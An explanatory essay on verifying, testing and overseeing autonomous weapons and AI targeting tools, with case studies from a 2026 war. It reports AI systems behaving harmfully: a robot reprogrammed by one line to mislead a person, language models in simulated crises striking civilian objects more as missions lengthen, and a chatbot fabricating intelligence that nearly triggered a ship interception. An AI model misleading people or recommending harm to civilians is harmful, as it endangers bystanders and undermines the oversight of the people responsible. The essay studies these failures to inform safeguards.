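No proof can establish that a list of rules is complete. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), researchers asked experts to judge the rules for a care robot and name any that were missing. The experts disagreed about whether one clause on consent protected the user's autonomy or merely met a legal requirement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an attempt to automate part of this work. A language model invents a situation that challenges a rule, and the answer becomes an amendment that makes the rule more general. This could produce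 far more test cases than a committee could, but the model may overlook the same cases when inventing situations that it overlooked when writing the rules.

### Proving that software follows its rules

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has a stated property. One method, model checking, explores every possible run of a program instead of a sample. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine, the simulator Winfield's robot used to try to keep others out of a hole.

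Model checking needs a finite number of situations, so the researchers rebuilt the experiment as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could cross the grid in one move. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its destination | Proved |
| Neither person ever falls in | Not proved; the second person falls in 71.9% of the time |
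| If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in | Proved for both people |

The last two results are consistent because whenever the second person fell, the hole lay between them and the robot, so the robot had no safe path. The robot had put itself in that position by first moving to a far corner, the safe square closest to its destination. The engine simulated only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues note that it therefore cannot detect when an action will lead to a situation with only bad options.

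They also tested the engine separately from the grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as "person falls in hole" or "robot collides". The model checker covered all 65,536 cases. It proved, as ordinary trials could not, that the engine selects an action it predicts will lead to a person falling in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

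The engine would also let the robot fall into the hole to spare a person a collision. Its designers intended this ranking, and the proof confirms that the software has it but does not show that the ranking is wise. Dennis and colleagues concede that their language cannot express sensible exceptions, such as letting a robot avoid its own destruction by moving slightly too close to a person.

Similar proofs exist for plans. Dennis and colleagues describe earlier work on autonomous vehicles, which proved that the controlling software never carries out a plan it "knows" is unethical if an ethical one is available. If every plan breaks some principle, the software picks the least unethical one.

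#### Beliefs and facts

All these proofs are about what the software believes, meaning the information it has stored. For the drone, a verifier might prove

□(B(someone is in the house) → ¬fire)

Here □ means "always", B(p) means "the drone's software believes p", and ¬ means "not". The property could be true without exception while the drone killed a family, because the heat camera had failed to detect them and the software believed that the house was empty. To protect the family, the designers would also need evidence for

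□(someone is in the house → B(someone is in the house))

Examining the decision software cannot supply that evidence. Engineers have to gather it through trials, because it depends on walls, weather, cameras and an enemy who may be hiding people, and they can express it only as a probability. If the recognition software misses people in 10% of occupied houses, even a perfect proof of the first property does not reduce that error rate.

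The first proof is still useful because it rules out faults in which the drone has the right information and fires anyway. After an accident, investigators could also focus on the information the drone acted on and how it arrived at it.

### One line of code

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield writes that his robot has no choice but to follow the harm-minimising rules coded into it and cannot justify its decisions. Its good behaviour therefore depends entirely on whoever controls the code.

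Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little an ill-intentioned programmer would have to change. One small humanoid robot played a person choosing between two buttons, one of which earned a reward. A second robot knew the right button and acted as assistant. It predicted which button the "person" was walking towards and considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It gave each predicted outcome a value *q*, based on a value for the person (*q*ₕ) and a value for itself (*q*ₑ):

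- With *q* = *q*ₕ, the robot was helpful. It pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.
- With *q* = *q*ₑ, it was competitive. It went to the rewarded button itself, whatever the person did.
- With *q* = −*q*ₕ, it was aggressive. It directed the person away from the right button, although it gained nothing by doing so.

The three versions differed in only one line. Everything else that made the robot helpful, including its ability to predict how the person would respond to advice, also made it good at misleading them.

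The drone's goal function has the same weakness. If someone changes the minus sign in front of *w*, the weight on a civilian death, to a plus, an immediate strike scores 90 + *w* instead of 90 − *w*, and attacks that kill more villagers score higher. The 2009 governor has a similar weakness, because a setting marks each of its rules as active or inactive. Changes to the stored laws of war need special permission under a "two-key" system, which makes it harder for one person to tamper with them but doesn't stop a government that wants them removed.

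A planner that can predict where families will shelter can also use that prediction to find them if someone rewrites its software. Any weapon becomes more dangerous if its software is rewritten, and a guided missile needs only new coordinates, but a missile has no model of how people behave. The experiment had only three repetitions per condition, but its conclusion rests on how the software works and doesn't need a large sample.

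Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and a drone without a radio link could not make the check. They concluded that preventing misuse is a task for law and regulation rather than engineering.

### Testing planners up to 2026

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is the most ambitious public attempt to measure whether autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. It is separate from the robot constitutions project's benchmark, which is also called ASIMOV. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for methods of measuring how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme builds no weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller reports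 in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, and DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists no results.

At least one paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), appears to come from the ASIMOV programme. It acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the programme, but the researchers' institutions closely match the team that Kitware (2024) announced for its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. *REBAR* breaks the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

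Its scoring needs careful reading. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a system's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passed. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests passed. The paper's worked example has three tests, with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

| | Tests passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | All three | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Only the two harder ones | 50 | 67% |
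| Average | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest test raised the score from 30 to 50. An official who saw only the score would think the system had improved, so anyone who uses REBAR to approve a weapon needs both figures.

Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked it as a target. Across 215 configurations, the drone was good at telling military objects from civilian ones and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be.

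The drone could recognise bystanders, so faulty perception does not explain the failure. The paper's conditions for engaging a target cover certainty, multiple viewpoints and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The drone may have lacked a rule that the 2009 governor would have applied. Its reasoning software builds on the same language-model planner that Ravichandran and colleagues used with RoboGuard, so adding a guardrail with a bystander rule would be an obvious next experiment. REBAR can detect such an omission before deployment, but Diller and colleagues say that it cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering.

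Automated tests also contain moral choices. Akay and colleagues, at a university that holds another of the ASIMOV contracts, propose using a simulation to calculate how much weight each ethical factor should get. The more a factor varies across scenarios, the more weight it gets. They accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should therefore count for less. This may help a tester tell scenarios apart, but it is a poor way to judge a weapon, because if the weapon always killed many civilians, those deaths would barely count in its assessment.

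Akay and colleagues' worked example compares two kinds of mission. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. Two purely data-driven methods weight the factors about equally and favour using the weapon in the first mission. A third method includes an expert's prior judgement, gives proportionality 93% of the weight and favours the second. They conclude that human judgement matters, but also suggest that a weapon could calculate such weights itself before deciding whether to fire. That would remove the TNO scheme's main safeguard, which is that only people may set the weights.

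*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is the closest test of legal targeting by language models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed forces in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The trend within each crisis is more relevant to certification. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a planner that passes a short test could still break the limit later in a long mission.

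## Human approval and veto during operation

A person can still stop an attack that satisfies every stored rule, for example with the commander's veto that Elands and colleagues propose. According to Davidovic, all current policy proposals for governing AI-enabled weapons call for human judgement somewhere in the weapon's life or in the kill chain.

A drone that needs approval to strike holds fire if its supervisor does nothing, for instance because the radio has failed or another drone needs attention. A drone subject only to a veto strikes in the same situation, so a veto depends more heavily on the supervisor's attention.

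### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time to check a proposed plan as well as read it. Suppose a launcher will disappear into the woods in two minutes, and messages between a drone and the supervising officer take 20 seconds each way. The officer then has 80 seconds to read the plan, question it, consult someone and reply.

The officer also needs information that does not come from the drone, because a second source can help more than a longer look at the drone's data, even if that source is less reliable. If the drone's heat camera misses people in 10% of occupied houses, an officer who looks at the same heat picture will usually miss them too. A patrol watching the house might overlook a family 20% of the time, but if the patrol's mistakes are independent of the camera's, both will miss the family only 2% of the time.

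To understand the plan, an officer needs to know what the planner rejected and how close the decision was. With a civilian weight of 20, striking scored 70 points and following scored 58, and a single heat reading reversed the order. An officer who sees only "recommended: strike now" cannot tell that a safer option came second, or which fact would have put it first.

Finally, the supervisor must be free to refuse. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that he is the sort of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov had reason to doubt the warning, since the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real first strike to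 be massive. He also took a considerable personal risk, which armed forces can't rely on every supervisor to do. An officer who has to justify each refusal but no approvals will soon learn that approving is easier.

### Why a plan is harder to review than a target

An officer who reviews a target mostly has to establish facts about the present. A plan adds claims about the future and judgements about what matters. For the option "follow, wait for open road, strike", the officer would have to answer questions of several kinds:

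| Question | Kind of judgement | What could help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vehicle a launcher? | Fact | Other images, a second sensor |
| Will it reach open road before it fires? | Prediction | The planner's record in similar cases |
| Is a 2% chance of killing five people acceptable for a 60% chance of destroying it? | Value | Law, orders and the officer's own judgement |
| Is there a better option? | Comparison | The options that the planner rejected, and ones it never generated |

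More time with the photographs helps an officer answer only the first question. The second has no answer yet, and an officer who has never seen the planner's track record can only guess whether its "60%" is reliable. The third question has no factual answer.

Even a plan with only five steps, each of which can succeed or fail, has 32 possible futures. An officer who spends ten seconds on each needs five minutes and 20 seconds, by which time the launcher in the village has gone. Software can save time by showing only the most important futures, but then the officer depends on how the software selects them. In the plan that destroyed the bridge and cratered the road, a summary of expected casualties would have looked reassuring because it left out the lost route to the hospital.

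Planning systems revise their plans during operation. If an officer has to approve every revision, requests may arrive faster than anyone can answer them. The officer could instead give one approval that covers all later revisions, but that means approving plans without seeing them.

Armed forces already have to review machine-made plans at headquarters. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described Maven identifying the unit best placed to strike a target and generating courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan strikes in Maven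 by clicking, dragging and dropping, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Staff can make a plan faster this way, but judging whether it is wise may take as long as before.

### Eighty-six seconds

US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. One reviewer working all 24 hours without a pause would have about 86 seconds for each target. That is enough time to look at a photograph and read a paragraph, but it is about a quarter of the time needed for the 32 futures above.

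Nobody has to do this alone, of course. If *n* reviewers are on duty at any moment and each of *N* targets gets *k* separate checks, the time for each check is

t = 86,400 × n / (N × k) seconds

| Reviewers on duty | Checks per target | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 72 minutes |

A headquarters needs 300 people to keep 100 reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts. That is expensive but possible for a large military.

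Reviewers can also start early. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying *The Washington Post*, reports that US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. The 86 seconds is therefore the pace a single commander would face if every strike needed a personal decision on the day, not the time anybody actually spent on a target. However, a file checked carefully two years ago may describe a building that has since changed its use.

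Adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same faulty database. A hundred people can each spend an hour confirming that a building is a barracks if every record they open lists it as one. Dividing the work also makes it harder to notice the combined effect of strikes, since separate reviewers could approve strikes on a bridge, a road and a launcher without seeing that together they would cut off a village. Someone has to review the whole plan, and adding reviewers for individual strikes does not give that person more time.

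When errors are rare, most of the reviewers' objections can also be mistaken. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers catch nine of them but also object to 5% of the sound ones. The commander then receives nine correct objections and about 50 mistaken ones. A commander in a hurry may well start to overrule objections as a result.

Some forces appear to have spent far less time reviewing targets than the table suggests is necessary. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, a system that Israel used early in the Gaza war to identify suspected Hamas members as targets. Keating recounts that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One of the magazine's anonymous sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes this and says its analysts examine targets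 independently.

### Accepting the machine's advice too readily

Even a supervisor with enough time to review a machine's advice may accept it too readily and miss problems the machine has not flagged, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In a study published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both over-reliance on AI advice and aversion to it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too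 much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' use of advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could take them from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about the people who knew a little may explain the result. The participants were members of the public, and their answers did not affect any real aircraft.

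Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also in 2024, ran a study designed to make the stakes feel higher. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which was which, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. This casts doubt on the common remedy of having supervisors form their own view before they see the machine's, because the participants had done that and many still changed their minds.

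There is less evidence about military users. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on what the weapons could do, how well they worked and who oversaw them. But the survey measured attitudes in a classroom, and the same officers might behave differently late in a shift, after reviewing several hundred targets.

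During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. On this evidence, training alone can lead operators either to doubt the software or to obey it, depending on what the instructors reward.

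### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that at least one US missile had hit the school, and that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published the Pentagon's investigation. *Newsweek* reported in late November that the findings were still unreleased.

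The intelligence failure is better documented than the role of AI. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

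Accounts of AI's role conflict. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude, the language model Anthropic supplied, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's sources also blamed people. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the review as finding that flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline is stronger than this summary, since the review apparently named AI as one of several causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

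The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, human approval did not save the school, whether software or an old list first proposed it as a target. Approval might have failed because, according to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared recent satellite pictures with older ones. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. Another hour with the same file would probably not have changed the decision, but a few minutes on the school's website might have.

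US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether they did so here. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet the Article 57 duty to take all feasible precautions.

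US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, responded to the school strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could work well if the new check draws on different sources, such as public maps, which might have shown the school. Rechecking the old database would only repeat the mistake and add false confidence in the result.

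### The Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, people did intervene in time. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that US forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

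*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

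According to passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the intelligence report and found the chatbot's error. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is the source's opinion. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has published the intelligence report.

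If the account is right, the officials succeeded because they examined the material behind the finished report. They also had time to do so, since a cargo ship cannot disappear into a wood as the launcher in the village can. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

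The ship incident is weak evidence of how often such checks work, because the public hears about errors that were caught dramatically or killed people, and seldom about those that made no visible difference. Neither case involved a weapon acting without human approval, but in both, the people at the end of the process relied on information that others had assembled.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic thinks that language-model agents make this dependence so deep that human judgement loses its content. The argument concerns agents that combine and interpret battlefield data or manage a battle, where four features make them useful:

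| Feature | What it offers a commander | What moves from people to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent sends another sensor without waiting for an order | When to look further and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | It reconciles a drone video with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" | What conflicting evidence means |
| Goal-directedness | It breaks an order into smaller tasks and reorders them | What the commander's intention requires now |
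| Memory | It recalls that a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past events colour the present decision |

Davidovic gives the example of an agent that remembers how the shade of trees altered the colour of an enemy vehicle. The next time, it might accept a less certain identification or send a different sensor without going back to the operator. Memory can also lead the agent to treat two situations differently when they look identical to an observer, who then can't tell whether the agent had additional information or made a mistake.

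Davidovic concedes that people want human judgement for different reasons, among them safety, dignity and being able to say who was responsible, and looks for a minimum that would serve any of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Human judgement counts only if it is a key part of explaining and justifying what happened.
2. The selection and interpretation of data largely explain why a force hit one target and not another.
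3. When a language-model agent combines the data, it does the selecting and interpreting.
4. So human judgement in that part of the kill chain has no real effect, even if a person is present.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but replies that an earlier decision can be too distant from the outcome to explain it. Design and testing decisions are too distant when the agent rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on a growing memory. This reply is strong for an agent on a long mission with a broad order. It is weaker for one that starts each short task with an empty memory, because test results are a much better guide to what that agent will do.

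People might instead watch the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who demand human judgement, but doubts that anybody could follow so many decisions in real time. The overseer would need another AI tool to interpret the first, and would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected rather than whether to strike.

The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. In response, Davidovic compares this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, and although she signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the error.

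The comparison fits Minab well, although the known reason the decision-makers there didn't see the crucial note is that it was in an unconnected database, not that an agent left it out. It fits the ship less well, because the officials did the equivalent of asking for the whole police file. Final approval can therefore be meaningful when the person giving it can get the original evidence and has time to read it. Davidovic's conclusion is most convincing where an agent works through thousands of sensor readings in seconds and keeps only a few.

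A critic could also object that the argument would apply equally to human staff. Commanders have relied for centuries on staff who decide what to show them, and few people think this makes a general's judgement meaningless. But an intelligence officer is a person, so human judgement remains in that part of the process, and the commander can question the officer afterwards. A commander can also question a language-model agent and will usually get a fluent answer, but it is harder to establish whether that answer describes what actually produced the recommendation.

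#### Which planners it reaches

Davidovic limits the claim to a subset of language-model agents, and it should not be extended to every planner. If ARTUE, the naval program, attacks a submarine, a rule its designers wrote partly explains why. A planner with a fixed goal function is an intermediate case. The value people assigned to a civilian life still helps explain why it struck, but the planner's forecasts also affect the result, and nobody may have examined them.

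It also does not apply to every use of a language model. An agent that drafts three options and attaches the original reports leaves real work for an officer who has time to do it. An agent that may only cancel authorised strikes leaves the decision to attack with a person. Davidovic also thinks human control can reduce some risks from simpler AI, such as software that recognises objects for a one-way attack drone.

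#### Two ways to respond

Davidovic first considers banning the use of these agents to combine data and manage battles. She rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces and industry are already adopting the agents. But existing use does not rule out a ban, since most states agreed to ban landmines in 1997 after armies had used them for decades. The United States, Russia and China did not join that ban, however, and they are the states that matter most here.

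Her second response is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot have any effect. She calls insisting on a signature there "window dressing" that draws attention away from measures that might work. She recommends new testing methods, including tests of people and machines together, and stronger guardrails, some in parts of the system that no language model interprets. Where human judgement remains, she wants limits on how far it can be from the outcome.

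The risk in this advice is that a military that wants to move faster could rely less on human judgement but postpone the testing. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A legislator could take that testimony as a reason for better safeguards, but a contractor could also use it to justify dropping the approval step.

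Guardrails that don't depend on a language model's interpretation look the most promising, partly because they can be very simple. An ordinary program could block any target from reaching a commander unless the file contained a satellite image less than 30 days old and a second source from a different agency. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old. The date rule would have stopped that file if the database recorded the dates correctly, and someone would then have had to look at a new image of the school.

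## Limits set before launch

A commander can also make the decision before launch and let the drone carry it out with nobody watching. Armed forces already use weapons this way. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick particular vessels out of a group, within limits that designers or operators set beforehand.

People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation the machine will face, while people who decide on the spot may have the facts but no time to weigh them. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO describe this trade-off in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping live control for last-minute changes. Once the drone above the village loses its radio link, only the earlier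 decisions can still guide it.

### Five limits on the drone

Suppose the commander expects the link to fail and writes five limits into the drone's orders. All the numbers here are invented.

| Limit | In the village case | Futures it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only at targets on a two-kilometre stretch of open road | Strikes among the houses |
| Duration | End the mission after 20 minutes | Strikes based on hours-old information |
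| Target type | Attack only a vehicle that both radar and camera identify as a launcher | Most attacks on water tankers and lorries |
| Number of attacks | Fire one missile | A series of strikes that together cut off the village |
| Conditions for return | Go home if anyone else comes within 200 metres of the launcher, or if a sensor fails | Strikes that continue after the situation has changed |

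The time limit also shrinks the area a drone can reach, which grows with the square of its flying time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a one-way flight of nine hours could end anywhere within about 2.5 million square kilometres, compared with about 3,500 square kilometres for a 20-minute flight. A short mission also gives the commander's forecast less time to go out of date. If civilians have a 1% chance of coming onto the road in any given minute, the chance that some arrive is about 18% over 20 minutes and more than 99% over nine hours.

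The limit on attacks matters especially for a planner because it can combine strikes. Ten targets allow 1,024 possible combinations, counting the option of attacking nothing. A limit of three attacks leaves 176 of them, and a limit of one leaves 11. A system with one missile could not carry out the three-strike plan that cut the village off from its hospital.

Requiring two sensors to agree prevents some correct attacks as well as mistaken ones. If radar and camera each recognise a real launcher 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both recognise it only 81% of the time.

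Limits rule out only the scenarios that somebody thought to describe. None of these five limits would have prevented the roadblock that trapped families in the village, because the vehicle on the bridge was unarmed. Limits can also be badly chosen. The operators of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had limited it by both place and type of target, but the place they chose was a petrol station.

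### Making a decision and carrying it out

Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a decision that people have already made. A guided torpedo that hits its target, for example, carries out a decision people made when they launched it. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, or for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues place such machines on a spectrum and leave experts to judge how much freedom each has in interpreting its orders.

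The drone with five limits is near the torpedo's end of the spectrum, because "a launcher on this road with nobody near it" leaves little to interpret. A drone told to strike "if the harm to civilians is acceptable" would have to make the moral decision itself. The distinction is useful as a matter of degree but does not work as a strict rule. The researchers also say that a machine may do nothing on its own that influences the outcome of a moral decision. That would forbid the drone even to choose when to fire.

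A goal function complicates the distinction, because legislators who set the weight given to a civilian life have arguably made the moral decision in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They write that if all of a machine's values come from people, its choices might count as indirectly under human control, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control over very capable machines in complex settings. But the drone's choice also depends on a forecast it makes after launch.

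The same researchers had eight soldiers walk through a simulated search-and-rescue mission with an unarmed robot dog. Some wanted to stay in control without the extra work of approving many of the robot's actions, which favours setting limits in advance. But the soldiers felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing, and advance limits have to work in those conditions. They also warned that missions seldom go as planned, so the robot would need instructions for likely deviations. The trial was small and tested an early design, so it identifies soldiers' concerns but doesn't show whether advance limits work.

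### Orders modelled on medical directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal document for such decisions, called an advance control directive. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander states what the machine may and may not do while it is out of contact, and takes responsibility for the result.

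Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive, including the terrain and weather the system can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep for later review. The directive would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised. It should cover inaction too. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded ship, and the commander in the village example would also have to decide whether the drone should reveal itself to warn people.

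Before signing, commanders would have to learn how the system behaves through simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator could slow down a very fast system so that the commander can work through each choice, or speed up a slow one to keep the commander attentive. Lawyers, engineers and other experts would assess the scenarios with them. In medicine, a patient's directive carries less weight if doctors withheld important facts. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who signs without all the relevant information cannot bear moral responsibility for what follows.

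Devitt acknowledges that a good deal of evidence suggests care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways the directives did not cover. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. This reply works well for a simple weapon but less well for a planner, which is meant to handle situations that nobody listed. The analogy also fails on consent, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while the villagers have not agreed to any.

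Devitt's scheme gives most of the planning to people. Before launch, they compare ways of reaching the objective and choose the sequence of actions. The machine then matches what it senses to the scenarios in the directive and carries out the chosen actions. This makes its behavior easier to foresee, but Devitt also recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

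### Control without watching

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that meaningful human control does not require anyone to watch a weapon after launch. Wood points out that requiring direct control over every individual attack would outlaw anti-missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Wood also argues that soldiers control a grenade even though they cannot steer its fragments. Wood therefore locates human control in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

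In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the users still controlled the weapon, because they knew the risk and chose to take it. They must understand the weapon well enough to foresee its likely effects, and it must not keep learning in the field.

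This account makes it easier to say whose act an attack was, but it gives the villagers little protection. Wood accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using that control criminally. Control in this sense can still lead to terrible results, and Wood agrees that other legal and moral principles may forbid a particular weapon or attack.

Wood also separates systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will, such as headquarters software whose recommendations they simply follow. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square has decided what should happen there. Ordering a swarm to "end missile fire from this province" looks more like handing over the decision, because the machines have to work out what that involves. Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits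 on place and time and opposes open-ended programs, so Wood's defence of unwatched weapons does not cover a planner with a broad goal.

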